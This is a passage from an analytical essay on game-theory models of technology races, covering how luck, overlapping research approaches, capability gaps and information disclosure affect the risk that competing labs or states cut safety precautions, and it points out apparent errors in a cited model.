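The result for private information is less reliable. If the capability spread shrinks to zero, everyone has the same capability and knows it, so the safety level should match that of a tied race. At *m* = 5 and an enmity of 0.9, that level is 0.44, but the article's formula for private information gives 0.30. This is probably because the draft's proof adds the rival's luck to the rival's capability before the rival chooses its safety level, and so treats an unlucky rival as a weak one that has chosen to take more risks. In the actual game, luck comes after the choice. The error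 disappears when *m* is infinite, because luck then plays no part, and the formula agrees with the 2013 model. At moderate values of *m*, the formula overstates the danger, at least when capabilities are close together. Risk probably does rise with *m* under private information, since luck weakens the return to cutting corners there too, but this proof doesn't establish it.

### Luck that leaves the cliff standing

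It is tempting to conclude that any added uncertainty makes competitors more careful. But Drugov and Ryvkin showed in 2020 that this depends on the shape of the noise. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) gives their condition for contests of the kind Lazear and Rosen studied. One kind of noise produces at least as much effort as another in every contest, whatever the number of players and prizes, if and only if

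$$f(F^{-1}(q)) \ge \tilde f(\tilde F^{-1}(q)) \quad \text{for every } q \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

Here *F* is the distribution of a player's luck under the first kind of noise and *f* is its density. The symbols with a tilde describe the second kind. The expression on each side is the density at a given percentile of luck. If this density is lower at every percentile, close finishes are rarer and effort is lower. For the noise behind the logistic formula, the density at percentile *q* is *m* · *q* · ln(1/*q*), so lowering *m* reduces it at every percentile.

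Other kinds of luck do not make close finishes rarer. Suppose a coin toss picks the winner in half of all races, and in the other half the better performer wins, however small its lead. A competitor that drops all safety against an equally capable, fully safe rival then raises its chance of winning from 50 to only 75 percent. By that measure, this race is even less decisive than a logistic race with *m* = 2, where the same step raises the chance to 88 percent.

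Yet the coin-toss race is far more dangerous. A tied competitor can still raise its chance of winning from 50 to 75 percent by being very slightly less safe than its rival, though this jump is smaller than in the 2013 model. No fixed safety level is stable, so competitors randomise. At an enmity of 1, a competitor values only its own safe win. It can always take every precaution and rely on the coin toss, which gives it a safe win in a quarter of races. In equilibrium it does no better than this, so with two competitors, half of all races end safely and half end in disaster. In the logistic race with *m* = 2, the risk at the same enmity is zero.

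Luck therefore discourages tied rivals from cutting corners only if it makes narrow leads unreliable. Many small accidents of research, such as failed experiments and lucky guesses, would have this effect because any of them could reverse a narrow lead. The chance that a government cancels its programme for political reasons would not have this effect, because a narrow lead would still decide the race whenever the programme survived.

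## Not knowing which research approach will work

A laboratory that chooses the wrong approach loses no matter how fast it works, and one that is alone in choosing the right approach can win even if it works slowly. The logistic formula cannot represent this because it includes no choice of approach. The small model below includes that choice, but it is only an illustration and does not come from the literature.

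### A race with several approaches

Two rivals have the same capability, know that they do, and have an enmity of 1, so each values only its own safe win. Each backs one research approach and chooses a safety level *s* without seeing what the other has chosen. If only one rival's approach works, that rival wins at any speed. If both rivals' approaches work, the one with the lower safety level wins because it is faster. If neither works, nobody gets the technology and both payoffs are 0.

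Let *q*, the overlap, be the chance that the other rival's approach works, given that one's own does. A rival whose approach fails gets nothing whatever its safety level, so it can choose *s* as if its approach were certain to work. Its expected payoff is then

$$s \times \left[(1-q) + q \cdot P(\text{it is faster})\right]$$

A rival whose approach works gets a payoff of at least 1 − *q* with full safety, because it wins whenever the other's approach fails. With a lower safety level *s*, its payoff cannot exceed *s*, even if it wins every time. Safety levels below 1 − *q* are therefore never worthwhile. When *q* is 0.2, for example, full safety gives a payoff of at least 0.8, while a safety level of 0.7 gives at most 0.7.

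Between 1 − *q* and 1, the rivals still face the cliff from the 2013 model, so they randomise, as they did in the coin-toss race. All the safety levels they choose between must be equally good, and full safety is worth exactly 1 − *q* against a rival that is almost always faster. Each rival therefore expects 1 − *q* if its approach works.

If each approach works with probability *p*, the chance of a safe win by either side is 2*p*(1 − *q*). The chance that anyone wins at all is 2*p* − *pq*, since adding the two chances counts the cases where both approaches work twice. The risk of disaster, given that someone wins, is therefore

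$$1 - \frac{2p(1-q)}{p(2-q)} = \frac{q}{2-q}$$

If exactly one of *N* approaches works and both rivals choose at random, *q* is 1/*N*.

| Approaches (*N*) | Overlap (*q*) | Lowest safety level | Chance that someone wins | Disaster risk if someone wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% | 33% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 36% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 19% | 5% |

Uncertainty between even two approaches removes most of the danger, although a tiny lead still decides the race when both rivals choose the right one. A careful rival can count on winning when the other chooses the wrong approach, and cutting safety would reduce the value of that win.

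The protection is stronger if speed only shifts the odds when both approaches work, as in the logistic formula. Starting from full safety, a small cut ε costs a rival ε times its chance of winning, which is 1 − *q*/2. It gains *qm*ε/4, because the extra speed matters only when the other rival's approach works too. Neither rival cuts safety first as long as

$$m \le \frac{4}{q} - 2$$

When both rivals back the same approach, the limit is *m* = 2, as it was for tied rivals with an enmity of 1. When *q* is 0.5, meaning each rival has an even chance of meeting the other on a working approach, the limit is 6. At *m* = 5, rivals who share an approach choose a safety level of 0.4 and run a 60 percent risk of disaster, but full safety is stable if *q* is 0.5.

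### Why copying restores the race

The probability *p* does not appear in the formula for disaster risk. Suppose both rivals back the same approach, and it has only a 10 percent chance of working. Their precautions matter only if it works, and in that case it works for both of them and the race is tied. Each therefore chooses its safety level as if the approach were certain to work. Both drop all their precautions, so a disaster occurs in the one case in ten where the approach works.

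When rivals all rely on the same approach, shared doubt about whether it will work therefore does not restrain them. This includes the doubt Roussel and colleagues had in mind, about whether superintelligence is possible at all. Such doubt makes a disaster less likely because the technology may never arrive, but it doesn't make the technology safer if it does arrive. (Replacing the payoff of 0 when nobody wins with any other value would lead to the same choices, because safety levels don't affect whether anyone's approach works.) Whether AI developers all rely on one approach may matter more than how confident they are in it.

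Backing different approaches is not enough either, if most of them work. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) uses Covid-19 vaccines as an example. Oxford-AstraZeneca and Janssen used viral vectors, which researchers had already used in recent outbreaks such as Ebola, while Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech used messenger RNA, which had not been in practical use before. Both approaches produced vaccines. If each approach independently has a 90 percent chance of working, then *q* is 0.9 and the disaster risk is 82 percent, even when no two rivals share an approach.

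Rich competitors can also end up pursuing the same approach because they hedge by backing several. Hedging makes each competitor more likely to succeed, but it also makes a close race more likely. If two rivals each back three of five approaches at random, and only one approach works, a rival that has backed the right one has a 60 percent chance of finding that the other has too. The risk of disaster is 43 percent, compared with 11 percent when each backs a single approach.

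Rivals seldom choose an approach at random. Suppose approach A has a 90 percent chance of being right and approach B has a 10 percent chance. If one rival backs A with probability *r*, backing A is worth 0.9(1 − *r*) to the other and backing B is worth 0.1*r*. The two are equal when *r* is 0.9, so in the symmetric equilibrium each rival backs A nine times out of ten. They usually end up on the same approach, and the disaster risk is 80 percent, compared with 33 percent when A and B are equally promising. Better knowledge of which approach works makes this race more dangerous, even though neither rival has learned anything about the other's capability.

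Knowing which approach the other rival has chosen would have the opposite effect, if there is still time to switch. If two rivals discover that they are both on A, they are in a tied race that is worth nothing to either. One of them would do better to switch to B, where it has a 10 percent chance of a perfectly safe win, and the other could then take every precaution too. Deciding who switches is difficult, because A is worth nine times as much as B to a rival that has it to itself.

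Matros and Smirnov (2016), in *Duplicative search*, find that coordination matters in much the same way when two rivals search for treasure hidden on an island. If the rivals can't avoid searching the same places, the cost of searching equals the full value of the treasure. Each can expect a profit if they have even a limited ability to avoid overlap and the island is small enough.

### What draws rivals together

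For decades, economists have studied how rivals choose between research approaches, mainly to find out whether competition wastes research. When they call rivals' research too similar, they mean more similar than would be best for society if the technology could not cause a disaster. Their results still help show whether *q* is likely to be high or low.

In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) study two research teams that each choose a project from a range. The more similar the two projects are, the more likely they are to succeed or fail together. Projects in the middle of the range cost the least because unusual ones need more materials and preparation. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, and the team that produces it takes the whole reward.

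Dasgupta and Maskin prove that, under these conditions, competing teams choose projects that are too similar. When a team chooses a project less like its rival's, the rival becomes more likely to succeed if the team fails. Society benefits from this but the team doesn't, so the team doesn't move far enough from its rival. The same thing happens in the example with approaches A and B. If both rivals are on A and one moves to B, the mover's expected payoff rises from 0 to 0.1, while its rival's rises from 0 to 0.9.

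Rival teams end up with similar projects because the same approach is cheap or promising for all of them. Dasgupta and Maskin do not claim that teams want to resemble each other. If unusual projects cost no more than ordinary ones and were just as good, the two teams would choose opposite ends of the range, which would also be best for society. *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* (Bhattacharya and Mookherjee, 1986) likewise finds that neither firms nor society prefers correlated projects for their own sake. Dasgupta and Maskin call their conclusion tentative, but they end by complaining that academics "work on projects which are far too similar".

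Rivals in a race can also choose the same projects, because easy ones attract any firm that fears being beaten. According to *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017), firms race to make easy discoveries even when harder ones would be more valuable. But Bryan and Lemus also find that firms work on difficult inventions when they can keep more of the value for themselves. Patents and prizes may leave society worse off than no policy at all, according to an earlier abstract of the article posted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017). To correct the direction of research, a government would need to know about the inventions that nobody pursued.

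Higher stakes seem to make the problem worse. *Crises and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2020) argues that the large rewards available in a crisis attract more competitors, who then shift towards projects that are less promising but quicker to finish. The paper estimates the size of this effect from developers' choices during the Covid-19 pandemic between vaccines and treatments, and between new and existing compounds. If the same happens in races for dangerous technologies, the races with the most valuable prizes may also have the most overlap between competitors' projects.

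A technology may also need several components rather than one right approach. In *Selection Biases in Complementary R&D Projects*, Choi finds that firms then cluster on the easier component, because a patent on it lets them block rivals who succeed with the others. This reason for clustering is weaker in a race between states, which can ignore each other's patents.

### What keeps them apart

In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, the winner takes everything. *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) instead assumes that every firm that pursues the successful approach gets the new technology, and that these firms then compete to sell it. Exactly one approach will succeed, and all are equally likely to, but some cost more to pursue. Each firm can pursue as many approaches as it likes.

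Cheap approaches attract many firms, so a firm that succeeds with one will have to share the market. Expensive approaches attract fewer firms, so success with one is more profitable. Fiercer competition in the market makes sharing it less profitable, which leads firms to spread over a wider variety of approaches and duplicate less of each other's work. A merger reduces both variety and duplication. Letina mentions the merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which the US Department of Justice blocked in 1998. The main concern was that two suppliers of military aircraft and electronics would try fewer approaches than three.

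Racing rivals have a similar reason to choose different approaches. In the model of approaches, two rivals on the same approach would compete away the value of winning by cutting safety, much as Letina's firms compete away their profits by cutting prices. But this can only lead rivals to choose different approaches if they have some idea which ones the others are pursuing, and those running secret military programmes may not.

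Past failures can reduce the number of competitors. Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) describe how Didier Queloz, who began his doctorate in 1992, had to decide whether to join Michel Mayor's search for planets outside the solar system. A decade of searching had found nothing, which made success look less likely but had also discouraged many competitors. Queloz joined the search, and it led to a historic discovery. In the model, the failures lowered both *p* and *q*, and only the fall in *q* would make a racing team more careful.

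Seeing a rival's progress can also lead competitors to take different paths. In Kim and Poggi's model, firms can build a product with an old technology or first look for a new one that would let them build it faster. If the new technology is neither too easy nor too hard to find, both firms start by looking for it. If one finds it and the other can see this, the other switches to the old technology because it expects its rival to finish soon. Both paths still lead to the same product, so the split would not give either firm more time to be careful.

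Chatterjee and Evans (2004), in *Rivals' Search for Buried Treasure*, find no general tendency for competing firms to duplicate each other's work too much or too little. In their model, two firms choose between two projects in each period. Only one project is right, and each firm sees the other's past choices. If the projects differ only in how likely they are to be right, competition produces an efficient search. If they also differ in cost, for example, there may be too much duplication or too little. Even an efficient search could be dangerous in a race, because when one project is much more promising, the best way to make the discovery may be for both firms to work on it.

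### Dead ends that nobody reports

In Chatterjee and Evans' model, firms can see which approach their rivals are pursuing. In many real races, a competitor does not find out when its rival has given up on an approach. Akcigit and Liu (2016), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, study firms that hide their dead ends because they benefit when a rival pursues an approach that will not work.

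Two firms start work on a risky project that may be worthless. They could instead pursue a safe project, which is less valuable but certain to succeed eventually. ("Safe" here refers to the financial return, not to accidents.) If one firm discovers that the risky project is a dead end, it switches to the safe one without telling its rival, which may continue for months on research that cannot succeed. The firm that makes discoveries more slowly also becomes discouraged when it hears nothing from its rival, because the faster firm would probably have announced a success by now. It eventually leaves the risky project, which may still be good.

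Akcigit and Liu (2013), an earlier version of the article, gives an example with figures based on the drug industry. In it, the risky project has about a one in six chance of being good, and the slower firm gives up after 36 months without news. Firms spend an average of 14.9 years on risky research for each successful drug. If they told each other about their dead ends, they would need 11 years, and the research cost per drug would fall from $499 million to $382 million.

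Even slight rivalry can cause this. In the example, firms hide their dead ends even when the safe project offers a profit of only one dollar, and the resulting loss is $19.3 million. Real firms with so little at stake might well share anyway, but the example shows how little it could cost to get firms to disclose. Akcigit and Liu propose that a mediator collect a payment from one firm when the other proves it has found a dead end. In the one-dollar case, payments of 50 and 20 cents would restore full sharing. Akcigit and Liu do not claim that the scheme is practical, and it works only if firms can prove that a project has failed.

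When a race carries a risk of disaster, however, hiding dead ends has an advantage. A firm that quietly changes projects may have the new one to itself while its rival is still working on the old one, so the firm has less reason to hurry. If it had reported the dead end, both firms would have moved to the same remaining project and raced on it.

In the model of approaches, suppose two rivals face five approaches and someone publicly proves that three are dead ends. If the rivals choose at random from the remaining two, the chance that someone develops the technology rises from 36 to 75 percent, but the risk of disaster if someone does also rises, from 11 to 33 percent. If a fourth approach is ruled out, both rivals know what to build, and neither takes any precautions.

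## Unequal rivals and what they know about each other

Tied rivals are more cautious when luck matters, because a small lead is then worth little. When one side is clearly ahead, luck also gives the weaker side a chance of winning, which can make the race more dangerous. In the 2013 model, a leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity takes every precaution and is certain to win, so there is no risk of disaster. Under the logistic formula, the laggard sometimes wins, and it may have abandoned most of its precautions by then.

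### A test for full safety

Suppose both competitors have chosen full safety and *i* considers reducing its safety by a small amount ε. This raises *i*'s chance of winning by *m* · P(*i* wins) · P(*j* wins) · ε, which equals *m*ε/4 in a tied race, where both chances are one half. Because both sides are fully safe, winning is worth η more than losing. The added risk lowers *i*'s expected payoff by ε · P(*i* wins), since it matters to *i* only if *i* wins.

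P(*i* wins) appears in both the gain and the cost, so it cancels. Competitor *i* cuts corners if

$$m \cdot \eta \cdot P(j \text{ wins}) > 1$$

A competitor therefore has more reason to cut corners when its rival is more likely to win. The leader is more likely to win, so the laggard is always the first to give up full safety. In a tied race, the limit is still *m* = 2/η. As the gap widens, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100 percent and the limit falls towards 1/η. At an enmity of 1, tied rivals keep every precaution up to *m* = 2, while a laggard with almost no chance of winning starts cutting corners just above *m* = 1. If *m* is no higher than 1/η, nobody cuts corners, however large the gap.

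In a race with an enmity of 1, a decisiveness of 2 and a gap of 1, the laggard wins 12 percent of the time if both sides are fully safe, and its expected payoff is 0.12. Its best reply is to lower its safety to 0.64, which raises its chance of winning to 22 percent and its expected payoff to 0.14. The leader stays fully safe, but its expected payoff falls from 0.88 to 0.78, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 8 percent.

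A competitor that is far behind still maintains some safety. Cutting its safety multiplies its small chance of winning by *e* to the power of *m* times the size of the cut. At an enmity of 1, its expected payoff is therefore proportional to *s* · *e*<sup>−*ms*</sup>, which is highest at *s* = 1/*m*. A tied competitor would choose 2/*m*, so the laggard is half as safe. If enmity η is below 1 and the leader is fully safe, the laggard adds 1 − η to its safety level, because the leader's victory is also worth something to it.

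### How a known gap changes the risk

Once a competitor has started cutting, it stops when the gain from a further cut equals the cost, which happens at

$$s_i - (1-\eta)\,s_j = \frac{1}{m \cdot P(j \text{ wins})}$$

The left-hand side is what *i* gains by winning rather than losing. Neither the test nor this condition appears in the article by Emery-Xu and colleagues, but both follow from its payoff. Solving the condition for both competitors, with each safety level capped at 1, gives the following risks of disaster at an enmity of 1:

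| Decisiveness (*m*) | No gap | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 8% | 8% | 2% |
| 5 | 60% | 47% | 17% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 80% | 58% | 18% | under 0.1% |
| 20 | 90% | 59% | 14% | under 0.1% |
| Infinite | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In a tied race, more luck always lowers the risk until none is left. With a gap of 1, a race decided purely by performance carries no risk, but adding some luck makes it dangerous. The risk peaks at about 19 percent near *m* = 7.5, then declines as luck increases further and disappears shortly before *m* falls to 1.

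This is because luck affects both how often the laggard wins and how careful it is. At *m* = 5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.98 and the laggard 0.25. The laggard wins about one race in five, and its victories account for 15 of the 17 percentage points of risk. At higher values of *m*, the race is more decisive, so the laggard is even less careful but wins less often, and extra luck mainly helps it win. At lower values, extra luck mainly makes the laggard more careful, because it has less reason to cut corners.

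A similar rise and fall occurs with a gap of 0.5. This explains the mild decline above *m* = 20 that Emery-Xu and colleagues saw in their simulations with known capabilities.

The table also shows that the result for *m* = 2 is less reassuring when rivals are unequal. Tied rivals are perfectly safe there at any enmity up to 1, but at an enmity of 1, the risk for unequal rivals reaches almost 9 percent when the gap is about 0.75. That is still far below the 60 percent risk of a tied race at *m* = 5, so unequal rivals are well protected, though not completely, when luck plays a large part. The laggard can't close a gap of 2 even by dropping all its precautions, which would add only 1 to its performance. It cuts its safety anyway, but it wins so rarely that the risk never gets much above 2 percent.

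### Laggards that gamble

Laggards also take more risks in economists' models of ordinary research races, where no disaster is at stake. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, models an endless race in which each player chooses between steady and erratic progress. He gives conditions under which the leader chooses steady progress and the laggard chooses erratic progress, and compares this to the intuition in sports that the side that is behind has nothing to lose. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* models a race with two stages of innovation and finds that the follower is more likely to choose the riskier of two paths that require the same effort on average.

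Close races can also encourage risk-taking. Cabral and Anderson, in *Dynamic Competition with Choice of Variance*, show that patient players take risks when they are far enough behind and play safe when they are far enough ahead. They also give a condition under which both players take risks when neither is far ahead, and one of them then pulls away quickly.

"Risk" in these models means uncertain progress, which does not in itself endanger anyone else. A laboratory that bets everything on an unlikely idea but takes full precautions is taking a risk in Cabral's sense, yet is perfectly safe in the sense used by Armstrong and colleagues. A desperate laggard therefore endangers other people only if it can gamble by cutting precautions and finds that gamble attractive.

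Another way to gamble is to choose a different research approach. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models two players who each choose between two paths in every period. If they choose the same path, they succeed or fail together, so the gap stays the same. The laggard can catch up only by succeeding where the leader fails, so it wants a different path from the leader. The leader would lose more from being caught than it would gain from pulling further ahead, so it wants the same path as the laggard.

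If the paths are equally promising, both players need to be unpredictable, so each chooses each path half the time. If one path is slightly better, the leader favours it and the laggard chooses it less than half the time, giving up some expected progress for a better chance of taking a different path from the leader. The gap between them therefore tends to grow. If one path is much better, both players take it. Cabral compares the leader to the leading boat in a two-boat race, which sails the same course as the boat behind it. He suspects that the best strategy is more complicated with more than two competitors.

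In a race with several approaches, a laggard's wish to be different doesn't necessarily make the players less likely to choose the same one. With two equally promising paths, they still end up on the same one half the time, as if they had chosen at random. A leader that can watch the laggard and copy its choices might make this overlap more common. This could backfire, because a laggard that can't get ahead by taking a different path may try to do so by cutting back on safety.

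### When a laggard deploys too early

In the models so far, a laggard can choose how careful to be, but not when to stop researching and use the technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, adds that decision. Two states learn about a technology in three steps, and in each period each state has a fixed chance of reaching the next step. A state can wait, or it can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. At the second step, it can also deploy a weaker version, which is safer because the state understands it better. A deployment can win the race, cause a disaster or fail, in which case the race continues. At the third step, a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk.

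When the leader is at the second step and the laggard is at the first, the laggard has only one version to deploy, which it barely understands. If it catches up, it can deploy something equally powerful with less risk. When enmity is high and the laggard's version has a good chance of working, the laggard won't wait to catch up, and a race with a gap is more dangerous than a tied one. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's version is unlikely to work, the laggard holds back until it catches up, and the tied race is more dangerous.

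Let *e* be the cost of losing to a rival as a share of the cost of a disaster, and let *h* be the chance that deploying the less powerful version ends the race, either by winning it or by causing a disaster. The draft proves that, for certain ranges of the other numbers, the product *e* · *h* determines which race is riskier. The race with a gap is riskier when the product is above a threshold τ, and the tied race is riskier when it is below τ, unless the product is at most twice the risk of disaster from deploying the weaker version at the second step, in which case neither race carries any risk.

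That lower limit has a simple explanation. Two tied states that both wait for a safe technology each lose half the time, at an expected cost of *e*/2. A state that deploys early avoids this cost if it ends the race, so it gains *e* · *h*/2. It should therefore wait unless this is greater than the added risk of disaster. (Where the game has several equilibria, the draft considers the safest one, so real states might do worse.)

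A laggard's recklessness can make the leader take more risk too. A disaster harms both states, so a leader that expects the laggard to deploy a dangerous version may deploy its own sooner, to win before the laggard deploys. The leader may do this even if it would have waited against a more cautious rival.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe compare their laggard to a runner. Runners who are neck and neck won't cheat if they are likely to be caught, and a runner who is hopelessly behind gives up. The dangerous runner is slightly behind and can win only by cheating. In the logistic model, a hopeless laggard keeps racing but is harmless because it almost never wins.

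The two models can give different results when a laggard catches up. In the logistic model, only the difference in capability matters, and at *m* = 5 closing a gap makes the race much more dangerous. In the draft, catching up means understanding the technology better, so the former laggard can achieve the same performance more safely. Whether catching up is good therefore depends on how the laggard does it. Buying more computers brings a state closer to its rival without making it any safer at a given level of performance, but learning how the technology fails may make it a stronger and more careful competitor.

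Better safety can also tempt a laggard to deploy. In one of the draft's examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can if each attempt carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. Between 17 and 20 percent, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard waits. A discovery that lowered the risk of each attempt from 18 to 16 percent could therefore raise the overall risk, because the laggard might then deploy too. According to the *Safety Not Guaranteed* abstract, this warning applies only to races in which competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest versions. If they already are, making those versions safer reduces the danger.

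### What competitors know about the gap

All these results assume that competitors know how far apart they are. In a real race, each competitor might know only its own capability, or not even that. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the average disaster risk under no, private and public information when luck plays a part. According to their Proposition 5, the risk is always lower with no information than with private information, unless it is zero in both cases. Whether private or public information is safer depends on *m*.

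In their main simulation, with a capability spread of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when *m* is above 6. If this is right, the warning about too much information applies only to highly decisive races, as Emery and colleagues concluded in their earlier draft.

Their explanation is that a competitor may learn that the gap with its rival is wide, which lowers the pressure to cut corners, or narrow, which raises it. The formulas for a race without luck illustrate this. At an enmity of 0.9, a competitor with capability 0.5 that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.26. If it learns that its rival has a capability of 0, it raises its safety level to 0.56. If it learns that its rival also has a capability of 0.5, it lowers its safety level to 0.

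Discovering that a rival is close does less harm when luck affects the outcome, because tied rivals no longer drop every precaution. Luck should make less difference to competitors with private information, because their uncertainty about the rival already makes their chance of winning rise gradually with performance. Emery-Xu and colleagues support this with a simulation in which one competitor's capability stays at 0.5 while the other's varies. As *m* falls, the winner becomes safer much faster with public than with private information, even when the competitors are tied.

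They also try to explain the difference with a formula meant to show how the chance of winning changes with *m*, but the formula measures how much an extra unit of performance raises that chance. It still supports part of their argument, because in a tied race it equals the familiar *m*/4, which falls in proportion to decisiveness.

### Does public information become safer?

The reversal at *m* = 6 depends on the article's formula for private information, in which a competitor with capability *x* chooses

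$$s(x) = \min\left(1, \frac{\int_{-\infty}^{x} F(c)^{\eta}\,dc}{F(x)^{\eta}}\right)$$

Here *F* is the distribution of the rival's capability plus luck. Because the formula treats an unlucky rival as a weak one, it overstates the danger when luck matters. The calculation for public information doesn't have this error, so comparing the two makes public information look better than it should.

The size of the error can be estimated from the payoff itself. Let *P* be the competitor's chance of winning against a rival with capability *y*. With private information, a competitor that cuts corners should stop where

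$$E[P] = m \cdot E\big[P(1-P)\,\big(s(x)-(1-\eta)\,s(y)\big)\big]$$

where *E* stands for the average over all the capabilities that the rival might have. The left-hand side is the average cost of a small cut and the right-hand side is the average gain. An approximate numerical solution, again with a capability spread of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, gives the fourth column of the next table. The figures for public information at *m* = 4 and *m* = 7 are those that Emery and colleagues report.

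| Decisiveness (*m*) | No information | Private, article's formula | Private, solved from the payoff | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 36% | 23% | 31% |
| 7 | 7% | 44% | 38% | 47% |
| Infinite | 20% | 49.5% | 49.5% | 49.5% |

At *m* = 4, the article's formula makes public information look five percentage points safer than private information, but solving the game from the payoff shows that it is eight points more dangerous. Public information is also more dangerous at *m* = 3, where the risk is about 18 percent, compared with about 13 percent for private information. The reversal therefore seems to result from the faulty formula, at least for this capability spread and enmity. The advantage of having no information is even clearer than it was without luck.

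When races are less decisive, the payoff used by Emery-Xu and colleagues implies that public knowledge encourages weak laggards to cut corners, although their conclusion says it prevents them from doing so. A competitor that learns it is far behind also learns that its rival will probably win, which makes cutting corners more attractive. At an enmity of 1 and *m* = 5, a tied competitor chooses a safety level of 0.4, while one that knows it is behind by 1 chooses 0.25. A wide gap makes this race safer than a tied one, but only because the leader is more careful and usually wins.

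Their claim would be more plausible if laggards could leave the race. In the model, each competitor has a fixed budget and competing costs nothing extra, so a laggard has no reason to stop even when its chances are poor. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest extending the model so that competitors pay for their research, in which case some might do best by staying out. Public information might then be safer after all, because weak competitors would see that racing isn't worth the money. It would do little to deter a laggard close enough to hope for a lucky win.

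### The comparison without luck

As the last row of the table shows, the article's main simulation happens to be almost exactly at the point where, without luck, private and public information are equally dangerous. At an enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous for every larger spread.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give a different boundary. According to their article, public information is more dangerous without luck if μ is greater than ((1 + η)³ + η²)/3η, which is about 2.84 at an enmity of 0.9. The closed formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, which the article is meant to reproduce when *m* is infinite, give a square instead of a cube:

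$$\mu > \frac{(1+\eta)^2+\eta^2}{3\eta} \qquad \text{when } \mu \ge 1+\eta$$

At an enmity of 0.9, the right-hand side is about 1.64, so every spread of at least 1.9 meets the condition. With a spread of 2, the risk is 38 percent with public information and 30 percent with private information, although the article's condition implies that private information is riskier. The cube is probably a misprint, but it could mislead anyone who uses the condition to decide whether secrecy is safer, because it makes public information look safer than private information in some races where it is riskier.

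When enmity is lower, public information is safer in a wider range of cases. Without luck and at an enmity of 0.5, it is more dangerous only when the spread is above about 1.67. Below that, competitors gain more from learning that they are far apart than they lose from learning that they are close.

### Whether to disclose capabilities

Emery-Xu and colleagues advise making capabilities public when decisiveness is low and keeping them private when it is high. They think early research and new fields are usually less decisive, so their advice amounts to openness early in a race and secrecy near the end. If the reversal at *m* = 6 is an error, the case for early openness loses its main support from the model. At very low decisiveness, nobody in the model cuts corners, so disclosure would do no harm but wouldn't make the race safer.

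If a mediator who knew both competitors' capabilities announced only wide gaps between them, competitors who understood the policy would take silence to mean that they were close, and would cut their safety accordingly. To keep close rivals ignorant, the mediator would have to stay silent about some wide gaps too.

A stronger argument for disclosure is that competitors make mistakes about each other. In the model, a competitor with private information is uncertain about its rival's capability but knows the correct range of possibilities and how likely each one is. A real government might be convinced that it is far behind when it is ahead, as Emery-Xu and colleagues believe happened to the United States in the missile race of the 1950s. Reliable information would remove this false reason to hurry. But if the two sides are in fact level, correcting the mistake could make the race more dangerous.

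Openness may also change capabilities as well as reveal them. A rival can learn from a test result how far ahead the leader is, but a detailed technical report may help the rival catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* considers a world in which great powers can no longer keep secrets from each other. Openness would make two hostile states safer if it brought a dangerous laggard up to the leader's level of knowledge, but it could also make a harmless laggard able to deploy something dangerous.

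Leaders may deliberately share knowledge in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, studies a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. Cash would be a poor substitute because the leader could stop paying once it was far enough ahead not to fear the laggard resuming the race, and a laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. A single large payment up front would also fail, since the laggard could take the money and keep racing.

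Shared knowledge solves this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise. But Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards of leading are high, this bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. Neither side has to monitor the other perfectly, although in the basic model both know the gap. Disclosure can therefore make a bargain possible even where, without one, it would make the race more dangerous.

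Rivals who want to slow down together also need information about each other, because each must be able to tell whether the other has slowed down. *Racing to Ruin*, a paper described in Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2026), models two firms that raise the risk of a permanent disaster as they scale up a technology. It concludes that a stable slowdown depends on some transparency about the technology's development and on each firm being able to regard the other as trustworthy and rational. In the one-shot game of Emery-Xu and colleagues, neither competitor can respond to what the other does, so transparency cannot build that trust.

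## Stakes, number of rivals and shared accidents

In the formula for tied rivals, *s* = 2/(*m*η), decisiveness and enmity appear only as a product, so doubling one has the same effect as doubling the other. For example, two tied rivals with *m* = 4 and an enmity of 0.5 take every precaution. If the prize grows until their enmity is 1, they cut their safety to 0.5, as they would if *m* had risen to 8. A larger prize can therefore cancel the gain in safety that comes from chance playing a larger part in who wins.

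For the same reason, an outsider who sees two close rivals being careful can't tell why. A race with *m* = 2 and an enmity of 1 produces the same behaviour as a race with *m* = 10 and an enmity of 0.2. The rivals are careful in the first race because luck matters a great deal, and in the second because they have little to lose from defeat.

Tied rivals keep full safety at *m* = 2 only if they think defeat is no worse than a disaster, and a government might think defeat is worse. At an enmity of 1.5, the formula gives a safety level of 0.67, and a third of races end in disaster.

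### What makes enmity high

Emery-Xu and colleagues give two reasons why enmity may be high. The competitors may already be enemies, as when the United States feared that Germany would build the atomic bomb first. The United States presumably would have accepted less risk if its rival had been Britain. The technology may also give its owner a large advantage. Even bitter enemies are unlikely to take great risks to be first with a new tank or fighter jet, because coming second would do them little harm.

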